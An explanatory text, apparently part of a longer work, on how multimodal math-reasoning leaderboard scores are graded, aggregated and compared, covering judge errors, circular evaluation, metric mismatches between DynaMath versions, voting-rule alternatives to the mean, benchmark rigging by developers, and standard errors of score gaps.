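If a grader marks 2% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct, a model with a true score of 80% gets 79.4%, and a model with a true score of 50% gets 51.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 27.9, but the order stays the same. This happens whenever each error rate is the same for all models and the two rates add up to less than 100%.

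Error rates that differ between models are more harmful. Suppose two models both answer 73% of items correctly, roughly the average of the top three in the November table. If the judge rejects 1% of one model's correct answers and 2% of the other's, perhaps because the second model formats its answers unusually, their scores will differ by about 0.7 points, which is more than Seed1.5-VL's 0.4-point lead over GPT-5.

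A mismatch between a response and a reference answer does not show which step failed. For their training set, Lin and colleagues compared a strong LMM's answers with the stored answers to 2.29 million problems. The two agreed on 79% of problems overall, but on only 54% of those from Geometry3K, which is also one of MathVerse's sources. Some of the disagreements must be mistakes by the LMM, but others could come from wrong stored answers or from errors in extraction and judging. The percentages do not show how many came from each cause.

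### Responses that lose their ending

The final answer usually comes at the end of a response, so cutting the response short is likely to remove it. Every test has a maximum response length, counted in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Usman and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens and Lin and colleagues allow 32,768.

The lower limit would cut off many responses from a model that writes out long reasoning. Such a model wrote the worked solutions in Lin and colleagues' training set. The median solution is 2,038 tokens long, so a limit of 2,048 would have cut off nearly half of them. Usman and colleagues tested smaller models, which may write less, so their limit may have had little effect on those models' scores.

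Saving a response can also cut off its ending. VLMEvalKit saved responses in spreadsheets, where a cell holds at most 32,767 characters. In September 2025 the maintainers added another file format to avoid this limit. They also added a way to separate a model's thinking from its answer, which they strongly recommend for accurate scoring. Without that separation, an extractor might pick up an option that appears in the thinking but isn't the final answer.

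Users have to switch on both features. The November 2025 table has no column for such settings or for the harness version. Some of its models, such as Seed1.5-VL, came out months before the changes, so older code may have processed their responses.

Technical failures can also be scored as wrong answers. Duan and colleagues explain that VLMEvalKit now assigns a zero when the scoring software hits an error on some benchmarks that rely on an outside judge or run code written by the model. This keeps one bad item from stopping a long run, but the failure counts against the model.

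### Rotating the answer options

A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options will get about 25% of them right. Duan and colleagues report that the order of the options can also have a significant effect on results.

VLMEvalKit offers *circular evaluation* as an optional remedy. The harness presents a four-option item four times, shifting the options by one place each time. In the triangle problem, the answer 24 would appear once under each of the four letters. The model gets credit only if it chooses 24 every time.

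A model that guesses independently on each of the four rotations has a (1/4)⁴ chance, or about 0.4%, of getting all four right. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because the correct answer is at A in only one rotation.

Removing lucky guesses also widens the gaps between models. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected scores are

Ordinary score = k + (1 − k)/4

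Circular score = k + (1 − k)/256

Circular scoring counts a multiple-choice question as correct only if the model picks the right answer in every rotation of the options. On four-option questions, a model that can solve 60% of them and guesses randomly on the rest would average 70% under ordinary scoring and 60.2% under circular scoring. A model that can solve 40% would average 55% and 40.2%. Circular scoring therefore widens the gap between the two models from 15 points to almost 20.

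The method requires four responses for every four-option item, and a single wrong answer fails the item. A model with a 95% chance of answering each rotation correctly, independently of the others, passes all four only 81% of the time. The method also doesn't filter out informed guesses. A model that never saw the drawing but assumed a 6-8-10 triangle would choose 24 in every rotation. DynaMath's worst-case rule also requires every answer to be correct, but DynaMath varies the problem itself, so a fixed assumption is less likely to give the right answer every time.

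### Measured effects

GPT-5-mini offers a rough check on how much the settings matter, because Lin and colleagues also used VLMEvalKit and tested five of the leaderboard's six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Leaderboard | Lin and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 79.2 | 79.1 | −0.1 |
| LogicVista | 69.8 | 71.4 | +1.6 |
| MATH-Vision | 69.9 | 71.9 | +2.0 |
| MathVerse | 74.4 | 78.8 | +4.4 |
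| DynaMath | 56.5 | 81.4 | +24.9 |

Lin and colleagues replaced exact matching with CompassVerifier, a language model made to judge answers. That may explain part of the difference, but they also ran GPT-5-mini at its high reasoning setting, and the two sources may differ in other ways. The first four rows suggest that changing the setup within one harness can move a score by between zero and about four points, but they do not show how much of that comes from the judge.

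To measure how much the judge affects a score, someone would have to score the same saved responses with two different judges and keep everything else the same. VLMEvalKit makes this practical by saving the responses and the judge's verdicts in separate files.

A model's score also depends on how many responses count. Usman and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of MathVista's 1,000 testmini items from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and extracted all the answers in the same way. A single response was correct 54.0% of the time on average. Taking the most common of the 32 answers gave 63.2%. At least one of the 32 was correct for 89.4% of the items. The last figure is a ceiling, since nobody could pick out the correct response every time without knowing the answer. Still, a carelessly made table could list any of the three as the model's MathVista score.

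Grading methods can also vary between the columns of one table. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) graded MathVerse responses using VLMEvalKit with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but graded MathVista and MATH-Vision responses using exact matching and rules from the official toolkits. Readers can reasonably compare two models within one of those columns, but differences between one model's scores across the columns reflect both how hard the tests are and how the responses were graded.

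### Two scores called DynaMath

The best model from Lin and colleagues has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. It scores 83.4 on DynaMath, while GPT-5 scores 60.9 on the leaderboard. Taken at face value, these scores put the small model more than 22 points ahead.

The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. The leaderboard's scores are consistent with the worst-case accuracy that Zou and colleagues defined. *MMFineReason* does not name its measure in its evaluation sections, but the measure is probably average-case accuracy.

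GPT-5-mini's two DynaMath scores are almost 25 points apart, while the largest difference on any other benchmark is 4.4 points. A better judge or more reasoning would be unlikely to raise the score so much on this test alone.

Arithmetic gives stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues report DynaMath scores of 69.4, 71.4 and 73.6 for three models they trained. None of these can be a worst-case score, because worst-case scores in this range always end in an odd digit when rounded to one decimal place. All three could be averages over 5,010 questions.

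The scores of OpenMMReasoner, an open model with 7 billion parameters, provide a further hint. Lin and colleagues list it at 69.1, while Wizwand's *Visual Mathematical Reasoning on DynaMath worst* (2026) lists it at 34.9. Given Wizwand's errors elsewhere, this difference would be weak evidence on its own.

An average score can't be converted into a worst-case score, because an average of 83.4% could go with a worst-case score anywhere from zero to about 83%, depending on how the errors cluster. The fair comparison is with GPT-5-mini, which averages 81.4% in the same table. The small model leads it by two points, but its standing against GPT-5 is unknown.

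### MathVerse, We-Math and MATH-Vision

MathVerse, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, can be run on one version of each problem or several. By default, EvalScope uses 3,940 samples, which are 788 testmini problems in five versions each, and reports each version separately. *ProxyThinker* also uses 3,940 samples and runs them with VLMEvalKit. The leaderboard uses VLMEvalKit too, but its scores fit a single version of the 788 problems, so the choice of harness doesn't determine which samples are tested.

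The choice of version can change a score considerably. If a model gets 80% on each of the four versions with text and 60% on the vision-only one, its average across all five is 76%. A table could correctly give either 76 or 60 under the heading "MathVerse". Lin and colleagues' label mentions only the testmini set, so their scores could be either kind. The 4.4-point gap between GPT-5-mini's two MathVerse scores might come from a difference in versions or in judges.

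We-Math can be scored by a strict or a loose rule, and the choice can change the order of models as well as their scores. Wizwand's *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning on WeMath* (2026) lists two columns, "WeMath-S" and "WeMath-L", which appear to be the strict and loose scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 36.3 and 53.1, a gap of about 17 points, which is close to GPT-4o's gap in the original paper. "Dense Cap SFT" beats "LVR" by 28.6 to 27.0 on the strict score but loses by 45.4 to 49.1 on the loose one. Scores from other sources can't be safely compared with the leaderboard's We-Math column without knowing which rule the leaderboard uses.

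A MATH-Vision score may cover all 3,040 problems or only the 304-problem subset. *ProxyThinker* uses the full set. Lin and colleagues' scores are also consistent with the full set, and GPT-5-mini's 71.9 can't come from the subset because no number of correct answers out of 304 rounds to 71.9%. Subset scores should not go in a column of full-set results, because those 304 problems may be easier or harder for a model than the rest.

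### What a score needs to carry

A score is comparable with another only if readers can check these details for both:

- **Items:** the subset, the version of the problems and the number of items scored.
- **Metric:** the exact rule, including how it combines variants or sub-problems.
- **Input:** the full prompt, whether it is the harness's default or the developer's own, and the limits on image size.
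- **Generation:** the maximum length, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, any tools, and how many responses lie behind each answer.
- **Grading:** the matching rules, the exact version of any extractor or judge with its instructions, and the treatment of responses without a clear answer.
- **Software:** the version of the harness and of the main libraries.

VLMEvalKit's maintainers warn that differences in library versions can make a user's results differ from the official leaderboard, and they recommend different versions of the same library for different families of models. They do not aim to reproduce the exact scores in every benchmark's original paper.

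Many papers report only some of these details. Lin and colleagues give the maximum length, the image limits, the judge and a small penalty on repeated words, but they don't name the metric they used for DynaMath. That omission probably matters more to a reader than all of those settings together.

Publishing the saved responses would solve much of the problem, since other people could score them by their own rules. For example, with a model's responses to all ten variants of each DynaMath seed question, anyone could calculate both the average and the worst-case score.

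## How six scores become one rank

Once the harness has produced six scores for a model, the leaderboard has to combine them. *Aggregation* is the rule that turns several benchmark scores into one number or one order. The Open LMM Reasoning Leaderboard uses the plain mean:

Average(m) = (1/6) Σ_b s(m, b)

Here s(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b. In the November 2025 table from Duan and colleagues, the six scores add up to 439.7 for Seed1.5-VL, 437.1 for GPT-5 and 435.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing by six gives averages of 73.28, 72.85 and 72.50.

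### What the mean assumes

Each benchmark contributes a sixth of the total, so a question in a smaller benchmark counts for more. LogicVista has 447 scored items and MATH-Vision has 3,040, so one LogicVista question moves the average about seven times as far as one MATH-Vision question. If the leaderboard pooled all the items instead, MATH-Vision would have the most weight and GPT-5 would come first, whether We-Math counted as 525 composite problems or as all 1,740 testmini items.

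The mean also gives a point the same weight on every benchmark. On MathVista, a point is ten more correct answers out of 1,000. On DynaMath, if the column shows worst-case accuracy, a point is about five more seed problems answered correctly in all ten variants. One of these gains may be much easier to make than the other. Zhang and Hardt (2024) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a mean then rewards progress on the easier test more than on the harder one.

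Although the six benchmarks have equal weight, those with more widely spread scores have more influence on the order, because only differences between models affect it. If every model gained ten points on one benchmark, every average would rise by the same amount and no model would change places. Among the ten models in the table, MathVista scores run from 73.1 to 86.8 and MathVerse scores from 44.8 to 81.2. Going from the lowest score to the highest on MathVista would add 2.3 points to a model's average, while doing so on MathVerse would add 6.1.

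At the bottom of the table, 360zhinao-pro-vision ranks tenth, just below R-4B, even though it beats R-4B on four of the six benchmarks by between 1.6 and 4.1 points. It trails by 0.9 points on MATH-Vision and by 16.2 on MathVerse, and the MathVerse gap is large enough to pull its mean below R-4B's. The low MathVerse score may reflect a real weakness or a failure of answer extraction, and either would lower the mean equally.

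Some scoring rules concentrate influence even more. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, which tests how well coding agents speed up programs. Its leaderboard's scoring rule can give most of the weight to a few tasks with low speedups, so a difference in rank may come from a few severe failures.

### Dropping one benchmark at a time

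A simple way to test a suite is to remove each benchmark in turn and average the other five:

| Benchmark dropped | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seed1.5-VL 73.28 | GPT-5 72.85 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.50 | GPT-5-mini 70.10 |
| MathVista | GPT-5 71.04 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.82 | Seed1.5-VL 70.58 | GPT-5-mini 68.28 |
| MATH-Vision | Seed1.5-VL 74.48 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.18 | GPT-5 73.02 | GPT-5-mini 70.14 |
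| MathVerse | Seed1.5-VL 72.08 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.62 | GPT-5 71.18 | GPT-5-mini 69.24 |
| DynaMath | Seed1.5-VL 76.72 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.74 | GPT-5 75.24 | GPT-5-mini 72.82 |
| We-Math | GPT-5 73.20 | Seed1.5-VL 72.44 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.40 | GPT-5-mini 69.96 |
| LogicVista | GPT-5 73.42 | Seed1.5-VL 73.40 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.24 | GPT-5-mini 70.16 |

Removing any one of the six benchmarks changes the published order of the top three models. GPT-5 ranks first when MathVista, We-Math or LogicVista is removed. When one of the other three is removed, Seed1.5-VL stays first but Gemini 2.5 Pro moves up to second.

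Seed1.5-VL leads GPT-5 by 4.9 points on MathVista, 6.4 on We-Math and 2.7 on LogicVista. It trails by 4.7 on MATH-Vision, 1.9 on MathVerse and 4.8 on DynaMath. Its leads add up to 14.0 points and its deficits to 11.4, so it is ahead by 2.6 points in total. Removing any one of the three benchmarks on which it leads would put GPT-5 in front, because each of those leads is larger than 2.6 points.

LogicVista is mainly a test of logic, so a reader has more reason to leave it out of a mathematics ranking than any other benchmark here. Without it, GPT-5 leads Seed1.5-VL by 0.02 points. Rounding each score to one decimal place could produce a gap of that size, so the two models are practically tied.

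GPT-5-mini is fourth every time, between 1.4 and 2.9 points behind the model in third place. It scores below GPT-5 on all six benchmarks, so no selection or weighting of them could put it ahead of GPT-5. But it beats the other two models above it on MATH-Vision and DynaMath, and a ranking based on only those two benchmarks would put it second and Seed1.5-VL fourth.

Whoever chooses the benchmarks can influence which model ranks first. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six benchmarks, and GPT-5 has the highest average in ten of them, Seed1.5-VL in eight and Gemini 2.5 Pro in two. Using accurate scores, ByteDance could publish a table of MathVista, We-Math and LogicVista that shows Seed1.5-VL ahead of GPT-5 by 4.7 points, and OpenAI could publish a table of the other three that shows GPT-5 ahead by 3.8.

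Dehghani, Tay and colleagues gave an early account of the problem in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). They averaged the scores of more than 55 models over different selections from the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways. Many of the models were variants of one design, so their scores may have been unusually close, but scores at the top of a leaderboard are often close too.

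Dehghani and colleagues also describe how a benchmark becomes standard. Reviewers ask for results on familiar tests, researchers supply them, and the tests become more familiar, whether or not they are good. Duan and colleagues say they chose the six reasoning tests because they are widely recognized, so their suite may share this bias toward familiar tests.

Later work has tried to choose datasets more systematically. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) uses an algorithm that looks for a small group of datasets that preserves the model ranking from a larger pool. This reduces the amount of testing needed, but because it takes the larger pool's ranking as the standard, it can't show whether that pool was well chosen.

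### Other ways to combine the scores

A different aggregation rule can reorder the top three even when the benchmarks stay the same:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Seed1.5-VL | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Geometric mean | Seed1.5-VL | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Standardized scores, all ten models | Seed1.5-VL | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Standardized scores, top three only | GPT-5 | Seed1.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
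| Mean rank, top three only | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seed1.5-VL |
| Mean rank, all ten models | GPT-5 | Seed1.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Median score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seed1.5-VL | GPT-5 |

The *geometric mean* multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. A plain mean gives extra influence to tests with more room for improvement, and Dehghani and colleagues mention the geometric mean as a remedy. In the November table, it keeps the published order but cuts Seed1.5-VL's lead to 0.1 points.

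*Standardized scores* deal directly with differences in spread. The leaderboard would subtract the benchmark's mean score from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

z(m, b) = (s(m, b) − mean_b) / SD_b

If the six z values were averaged, a point on MathVista would count about three times as much as a point on MathVerse, because the standard deviation across the ten models is 3.3 points on MathVista and 10.1 on MathVerse. That helps Seed1.5-VL, which is far ahead of the other models on MathVista. But standardizing can give small differences too much weight. If all the models scored between 95% and 96% on a test, those differences would have as much influence as a spread from 40% to 80% on another test. The result also depends on which models are included. With only the top three, GPT-5 ranks slightly ahead of Seed1.5-VL.

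*Mean rank* ignores the scores and uses only each model's place on each benchmark. Among the top three, the places are:

| Model | MathVista | MATH-Vision | MathVerse | DynaMath | We-Math | LogicVista | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 |

This removes the problem of comparing points across tests, but it discards the size of every gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Seed1.5-VL on DynaMath by 0.2 points, which is one seed problem out of 501. If Seed1.5-VL had solved two more seed problems, it would have ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro overall.

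Mean rank can also change when weaker models join the table. Suppose RBDash-v2.0-Thinking and 360zhinao-pro-vision, fifth and tenth in the full table, join the top three. On MathVista, RBDash scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 360zhinao ties with it, so Gemini drops from third to a tie for fourth and fifth, which counts as 4.5. The added models don't beat Gemini on any other test, or Seed1.5-VL on any test. Gemini's mean rank worsens to 2.25 while Seed1.5-VL's stays at 2.17, so Seed1.5-VL takes second place.

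*Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time, and the model with the higher score on more benchmarks wins. Other models can't affect the result for that pair. GPT-5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by four benchmarks to two, and Gemini beats Seed1.5-VL by four to two, so a consistent ranking would put GPT-5 ahead of Seed1.5-VL. But those two draw three to three. If Seed1.5-VL beat GPT-5 on a seventh benchmark, then GPT-5 would beat Gemini overall, Gemini would beat Seed1.5-VL, and Seed1.5-VL would beat GPT-5, whatever Gemini scored on that benchmark.

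The *median* is the midpoint of a model's third- and fourth-highest scores. It limits the effect of one extreme score but leaves out much of the table, including GPT-5's large lead on DynaMath. It puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 75.4, followed by Seed1.5-VL with 75.1 and GPT-5 with 71.6, so each of the three models ranks first under some reasonable rule.

### Arrow's theorem

Elections raise the same problem, since voters rank candidates and a voting rule has to produce one result. *Social choice theory* studies such rules. To apply it to a leaderboard, researchers treat each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

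- **Any input:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **A coherent order:** if the result puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- **Unanimity:** if every benchmark puts A above B, so does the result.
- **Independence:** the order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks order those two, and no third model affects it.
- **No dictator:** no single benchmark always decides the result regardless of the others.

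Mean rank violates independence, as the example with RBDash and 360zhinao shows. Pairwise majority respects independence but may not produce a coherent order. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain mean because the mean uses the scores themselves. Under the mean, adding a model never changes the order of two others, but this requires treating points from different tests as comparable.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed eight voting rules as alternatives to the mean. It tested how stable several of them were by starting with two systems and adding others one at a time. On the language benchmark GLUE, with 30 systems, the mean never reordered existing systems. The Borda count, which awards points by place and gives the same order as mean rank, reordered them about eight times per run. The Copeland rule, which subtracts pairwise defeats from pairwise victories, reordered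 them about three times.

The choice of rule did not always change the winner. On GLUE, all five voting rules produced the same winner as the mean, but on SuperGLUE three of the five produced a different one. Rofin and colleagues saw the voting rules as a more robust replacement for the mean. Later research has paid more attention to each rule's trade-offs.

Zhang and Hardt measured one such trade-off in 18 suites. Their *diversity* score is 0 if all the tests rank the models identically and approaches 1 as agreement among the rankings disappears. They also measured how far trivial changes could alter the final ranking. For the seven suites that average scores, they replaced some of the reference answers with random ones. This should preserve the order of models on a test while shrinking the gaps between their scores, which reduces the test's influence on the average. An algorithm then searched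 for the combination of noise levels across the tests that changed the final ranking most.

The more diverse suites were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two measures. In OpenLLM, which has six language tests and a diversity of 0.82, noise could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs. In GLUE, which has a diversity of 0.16, it could reverse 11%. For the other eleven suites, which use win rates, the researchers added weaker models instead of noise and found a correlation of 0.61.

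These figures are for the most disruptive noise that the search found, which in some cases almost removed a test. The change is also arguably not trivial, because adding noise amounts to changing the weights, and someone who cares about geometry but not charts has a good reason to do that. Still, even when at least half of the answers on every test had to stay intact, noise could reverse the order of 13% of the pairs in OpenLLM.

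The same diversity measure is 0.25 across all ten models in the November table and 0.97 across the top three alone. Largely the same models score well on all six tests, but which of the top three scores highest depends heavily on the test.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined when pairwise majority gives a coherent order. They used results from HELM, a project that evaluates language models, on the 57 subjects of the text benchmark MMLU. For each subject, the "voters" were different measures of performance. With three measures of accuracy, pairwise majority gave a coherent order in every case. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, such as response time and length, it did so in 81% of cases.

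Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle any combination of rankings, but real measures often follow a pattern. For example, it may be possible to line up the models so that each measure favours one point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of measures, pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The leaderboard's six tests all reward correct answers, which should help, but with an even number of tests, two models can tie.

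When there is no coherent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest naming a winner only if one model beats every other. Otherwise, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the November table, that group is Seed1.5-VL, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5-mini next.

### How many tests a developer would have to rig

Aggregation also affects how easily a developer could reach first place by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tests the developer would need to train on. They assumed that this training raises the model's scores on those tests but does not change its other scores or its competitors' scores. In the experiments, the model gets a perfect score on every test it was trained on.

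For rules that use only rankings, this is mathematically the same as *shift bribery*, an election problem in which someone pays voters to move a candidate up their lists. Finding the set of tests that takes the least effort is NP-hard under the Borda count, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because the researchers found exact answers for all the models in their study on a laptop, and the full analysis took about two hours.

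Under the plain mean, the best strategy is simple. Let G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ … be the possible gains on the tests, from largest to smallest, and let D be the gap between the model's average and the leader's. With n tests, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ n × D

The developer therefore starts with the tests on which the model has most room to improve.

The study applied four rules to 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. *Mean win rate* is the average share of models that a model equals or beats, and without ties it gives the same order as mean rank. The table shows how many tests the developer of a typical (median) model would have to train on:

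| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig because a perfect score on one test counts no more than a narrow first place. Under the plain mean, a few very large gains can make up for ordinary scores elsewhere. Under every rule, strong models need rigged scores on fewer tests. For the top quarter of models on MMLU, the typical number falls to 6.5 subjects under the mean and 21 under mean win rate.

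The result held when Gordienko and colleagues kept only one BIG-Bench Hard model from each developer account, and when they counted the questions in each test instead of the tests. But assuming perfect scores probably makes the mean look weaker than it is. If the gains were smaller, a developer would need more tests to raise an average by the same amount, whereas under mean win rate any score high enough for first place works as well as a perfect one. The researchers acknowledge that their model favours the developer, since leaked questions may not raise a score all the way to perfect and training on them can harm performance elsewhere.

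Under the same assumptions, any of the other nine models in the November table could overtake Seed1.5-VL by training on only one or two of the six benchmarks. Even 360zhinao-pro-vision, in tenth place, would need to train on only DynaMath and MathVerse. If the models were ordered by mean rank, it would need to train on four benchmarks.

### The case for a plain mean

According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests had different kinds of scores, which were hard to average. In 2025, a new HELM leaderboard used the mean score instead. Its maintainers objected that win rates depend on which models are compared and are too sensitive to small differences in scores.

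The same reasons favour a plain mean for the six reasoning tests, which all report percentages. Anyone can recompute the average from the table and see how much each benchmark contributes. A model's average also stays the same when others join the leaderboard, so readers can compare entries from different months if the tests and settings have not changed.

Models separated by large gaps mostly keep their order when the rule changes. GPT-5-mini stays fourth under every rule in the comparison that includes all ten models. RBDash, the next model, trails it by 5.3 points in the published table and by 4.3 to 6.9 points when any one benchmark is removed. The choice of rule matters most among the top three, whose averages are less than a point apart.

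A leaderboard could keep the mean and add the range of places each model takes when any one benchmark is left out. In the November table, Seed1.5-VL and GPT-5 would both range from first to third, Gemini 2.5 Pro would range from second to third, and GPT-5-mini would stay fourth.

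## How large a gap must be to mean anything

Seed1.5-VL leads GPT-5 by 0.4 points on one set of questions. On another set of equally good questions, each model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error estimates the size of this variation and can be calculated from a model's score and the number of questions.

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly. The item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

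Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-5 scored 81.9% on MathVista's 1,000 testmini items, so its standard error is √(0.819 × 0.181/1,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 points. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score, here 79.5% to 84.3%, is a *95% confidence interval*. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the model's true accuracy.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error in brackets beneath every score, along with the number of questions. The standard error formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool. MathVista's questions are not a random sample, so the standard error is only a guide to chance error. It does not account for biased question selection or scoring mistakes.

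A score's standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. On all 3,040 MATH-Vision items, GPT-5's 72.0% has a standard error of 0.8 points. On the 304-item subset, the same score would have a standard error of 2.6 points and a confidence interval of about five points either way. GPT-5's 4.7-point lead over Seed1.5-VL is four times the standard error of the difference on the full set. On the subset, the same lead would be only 1.3 times that standard error and could easily be due to chance.

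### The error of the six-test average

The standard error of a gap between two separately measured scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The table applies both formulas to the top two models, with all figures in points:

| Benchmark | Items assumed | Error, Seed1.5-VL | Error, GPT-5 | Seed1.5-VL's lead | Error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | +4.9 | 1.6 |
| MATH-Vision | 3,040 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −4.7 | 1.2 |
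| MathVerse | 788 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| DynaMath | 501 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −4.8 | 3.1 |
| We-Math | 525 | 1.8 | 2.0 | +6.4 | 2.7 |
| LogicVista | 447 | 2.1 | 2.2 | +2.7 | 3.0 |
| **Average** | | **0.7** | **0.7** | **+0.4** | **1.0** |

The error of the average comes from adding the six squared errors, taking the square root and dividing by six:

SE(average) = (1/6) √(Σ_b SE_b²)

This gives standard errors of 0.68 points for Seed1.5-VL and 0.70 for GPT-5. The lead of 0.43 points is less than half its standard error of 0.97. The lead would have to be about 1.9 points to fall outside the range that covers 95% of the differences expected between two equally good models.

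The leaderboard's scoring rule for We-Math is unclear, so the table's We-Math row assumes 525 independent items, one for each composite problem. If the column instead shows plain accuracy on all 1,740 testmini questions, the effective number of items lies between 525 and 1,740, because sub-problems of the same composite problem are not independent. Using 1,740 would reduce the errors of the two averages to 0.63 and 0.64 points and the error of the lead to 0.90. The conclusion is the same in either case. We-Math also gives half credit for some problems, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. Miller notes that it tends to overstate the error when items can earn fractional scores.

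LogicVista, DynaMath and We-Math, the three tests assumed to have the fewest items, account for about three-quarters of the variance of each average. MATH-Vision accounts for only 4%, so adding thousands of competition problems to it would hardly make the average more precise. Adding a few hundred logic puzzles to LogicVista would help much more.

Some gaps on single tests are larger than chance would readily explain. Seed1.5-VL's lead on MathVista is three times its standard error, and GPT-5's lead on MATH-Vision is four times its standard error. The two models therefore seem to differ, but which one is ahead depends on the test, and the differences nearly cancel in the average. This is also why the order at the top changes so easily when one test is dropped.

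Counting how many tests each model wins can mislead if the statistical error in each result is ignored. Miller gives an invented example in which one model beats another by about three points on each of two tests and loses the third by 2.5 points. Only the 2.5-point difference is statistically reliable, because that test has 5,000 questions.

### Comparing answers to the same items

The formula for a gap treats the two scores as if the models had answered different items. On a leaderboard, both models answer the same items, and items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A *paired comparison* uses this correlation by comparing the models item by item.

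If both models answer an item correctly, or both get it wrong, that item adds nothing to the gap. Only items on which they disagree matter. Let d be the share of such items. When the gap is small,

Standard error of the gap ≈ √(d/n)

Suppose two models each score about 80% on the same 1,000 items, and on 10% of the items only one of them is right. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.1/1,000) = 0.01, or one point. It would be 1.8 points if the models had taken separate exams. If one model gets 52 of those 100 items right and the other gets 48, the gap is 0.4 points and means very little. A split of 60 to 40 makes the gap two points, or two standard errors, which is just outside the range expected 95% of the time if the models were equally accurate.

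The more often two models agree, the smaller the gap a test can detect between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired error of a gap is about the same as the ordinary error of one model's score. For two models that each score 80%, this means they disagree on about 16% of items.

Under that rule, the error of Seed1.5-VL's lead over GPT-5 would be 0.7 points instead of 1.0, still well above the 0.4-point lead. An exact figure would require both models' answers to every item, but the published scores set a minimum, because two models whose scores differ by 4.9 points must disagree on at least 4.9% of the items. If the two models disagreed as little as their scores allow on all six tests, the error would be about 0.3 points. Even then, a lead would have to exceed 0.6 points to fall outside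 the 95% range, so item-level results could not make this lead reliable.

Miller also calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That example assumes the evaluator knows each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. With a single right-or-wrong answer per question, the same formula gives almost 3,900 questions under the assumptions Miller uses in another example. None of the six tests has that many items as the leaderboard seems to score them.

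### Why ten variants are not ten items

DynaMath's 5,010 questions are variants of 501 seed problems. A model that cannot read a certain kind of graph will probably fail several variants of the same problem. Each failure after the first adds less information than a failure on a new problem would.

Statisticians call a group of related items, such as the ten variants of a DynaMath question, a *cluster*. A *clustered standard error* allows for the similarity of scores within each cluster. DynaMath would count as 501 independent items if models always got all ten variants of a question right or all ten wrong, and as 5,010 if the variants were as different as unrelated questions.

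Treating GPT-4o's 5,010 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The model's average accuracy of 63.7% and worst-case accuracy of 34.7% limit how its correct answers can be spread across the seeds, and every possible spread gives a standard error, clustered by seed, between 1.2 and 2.0 points. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore too small by a factor of 1.7 to 3.

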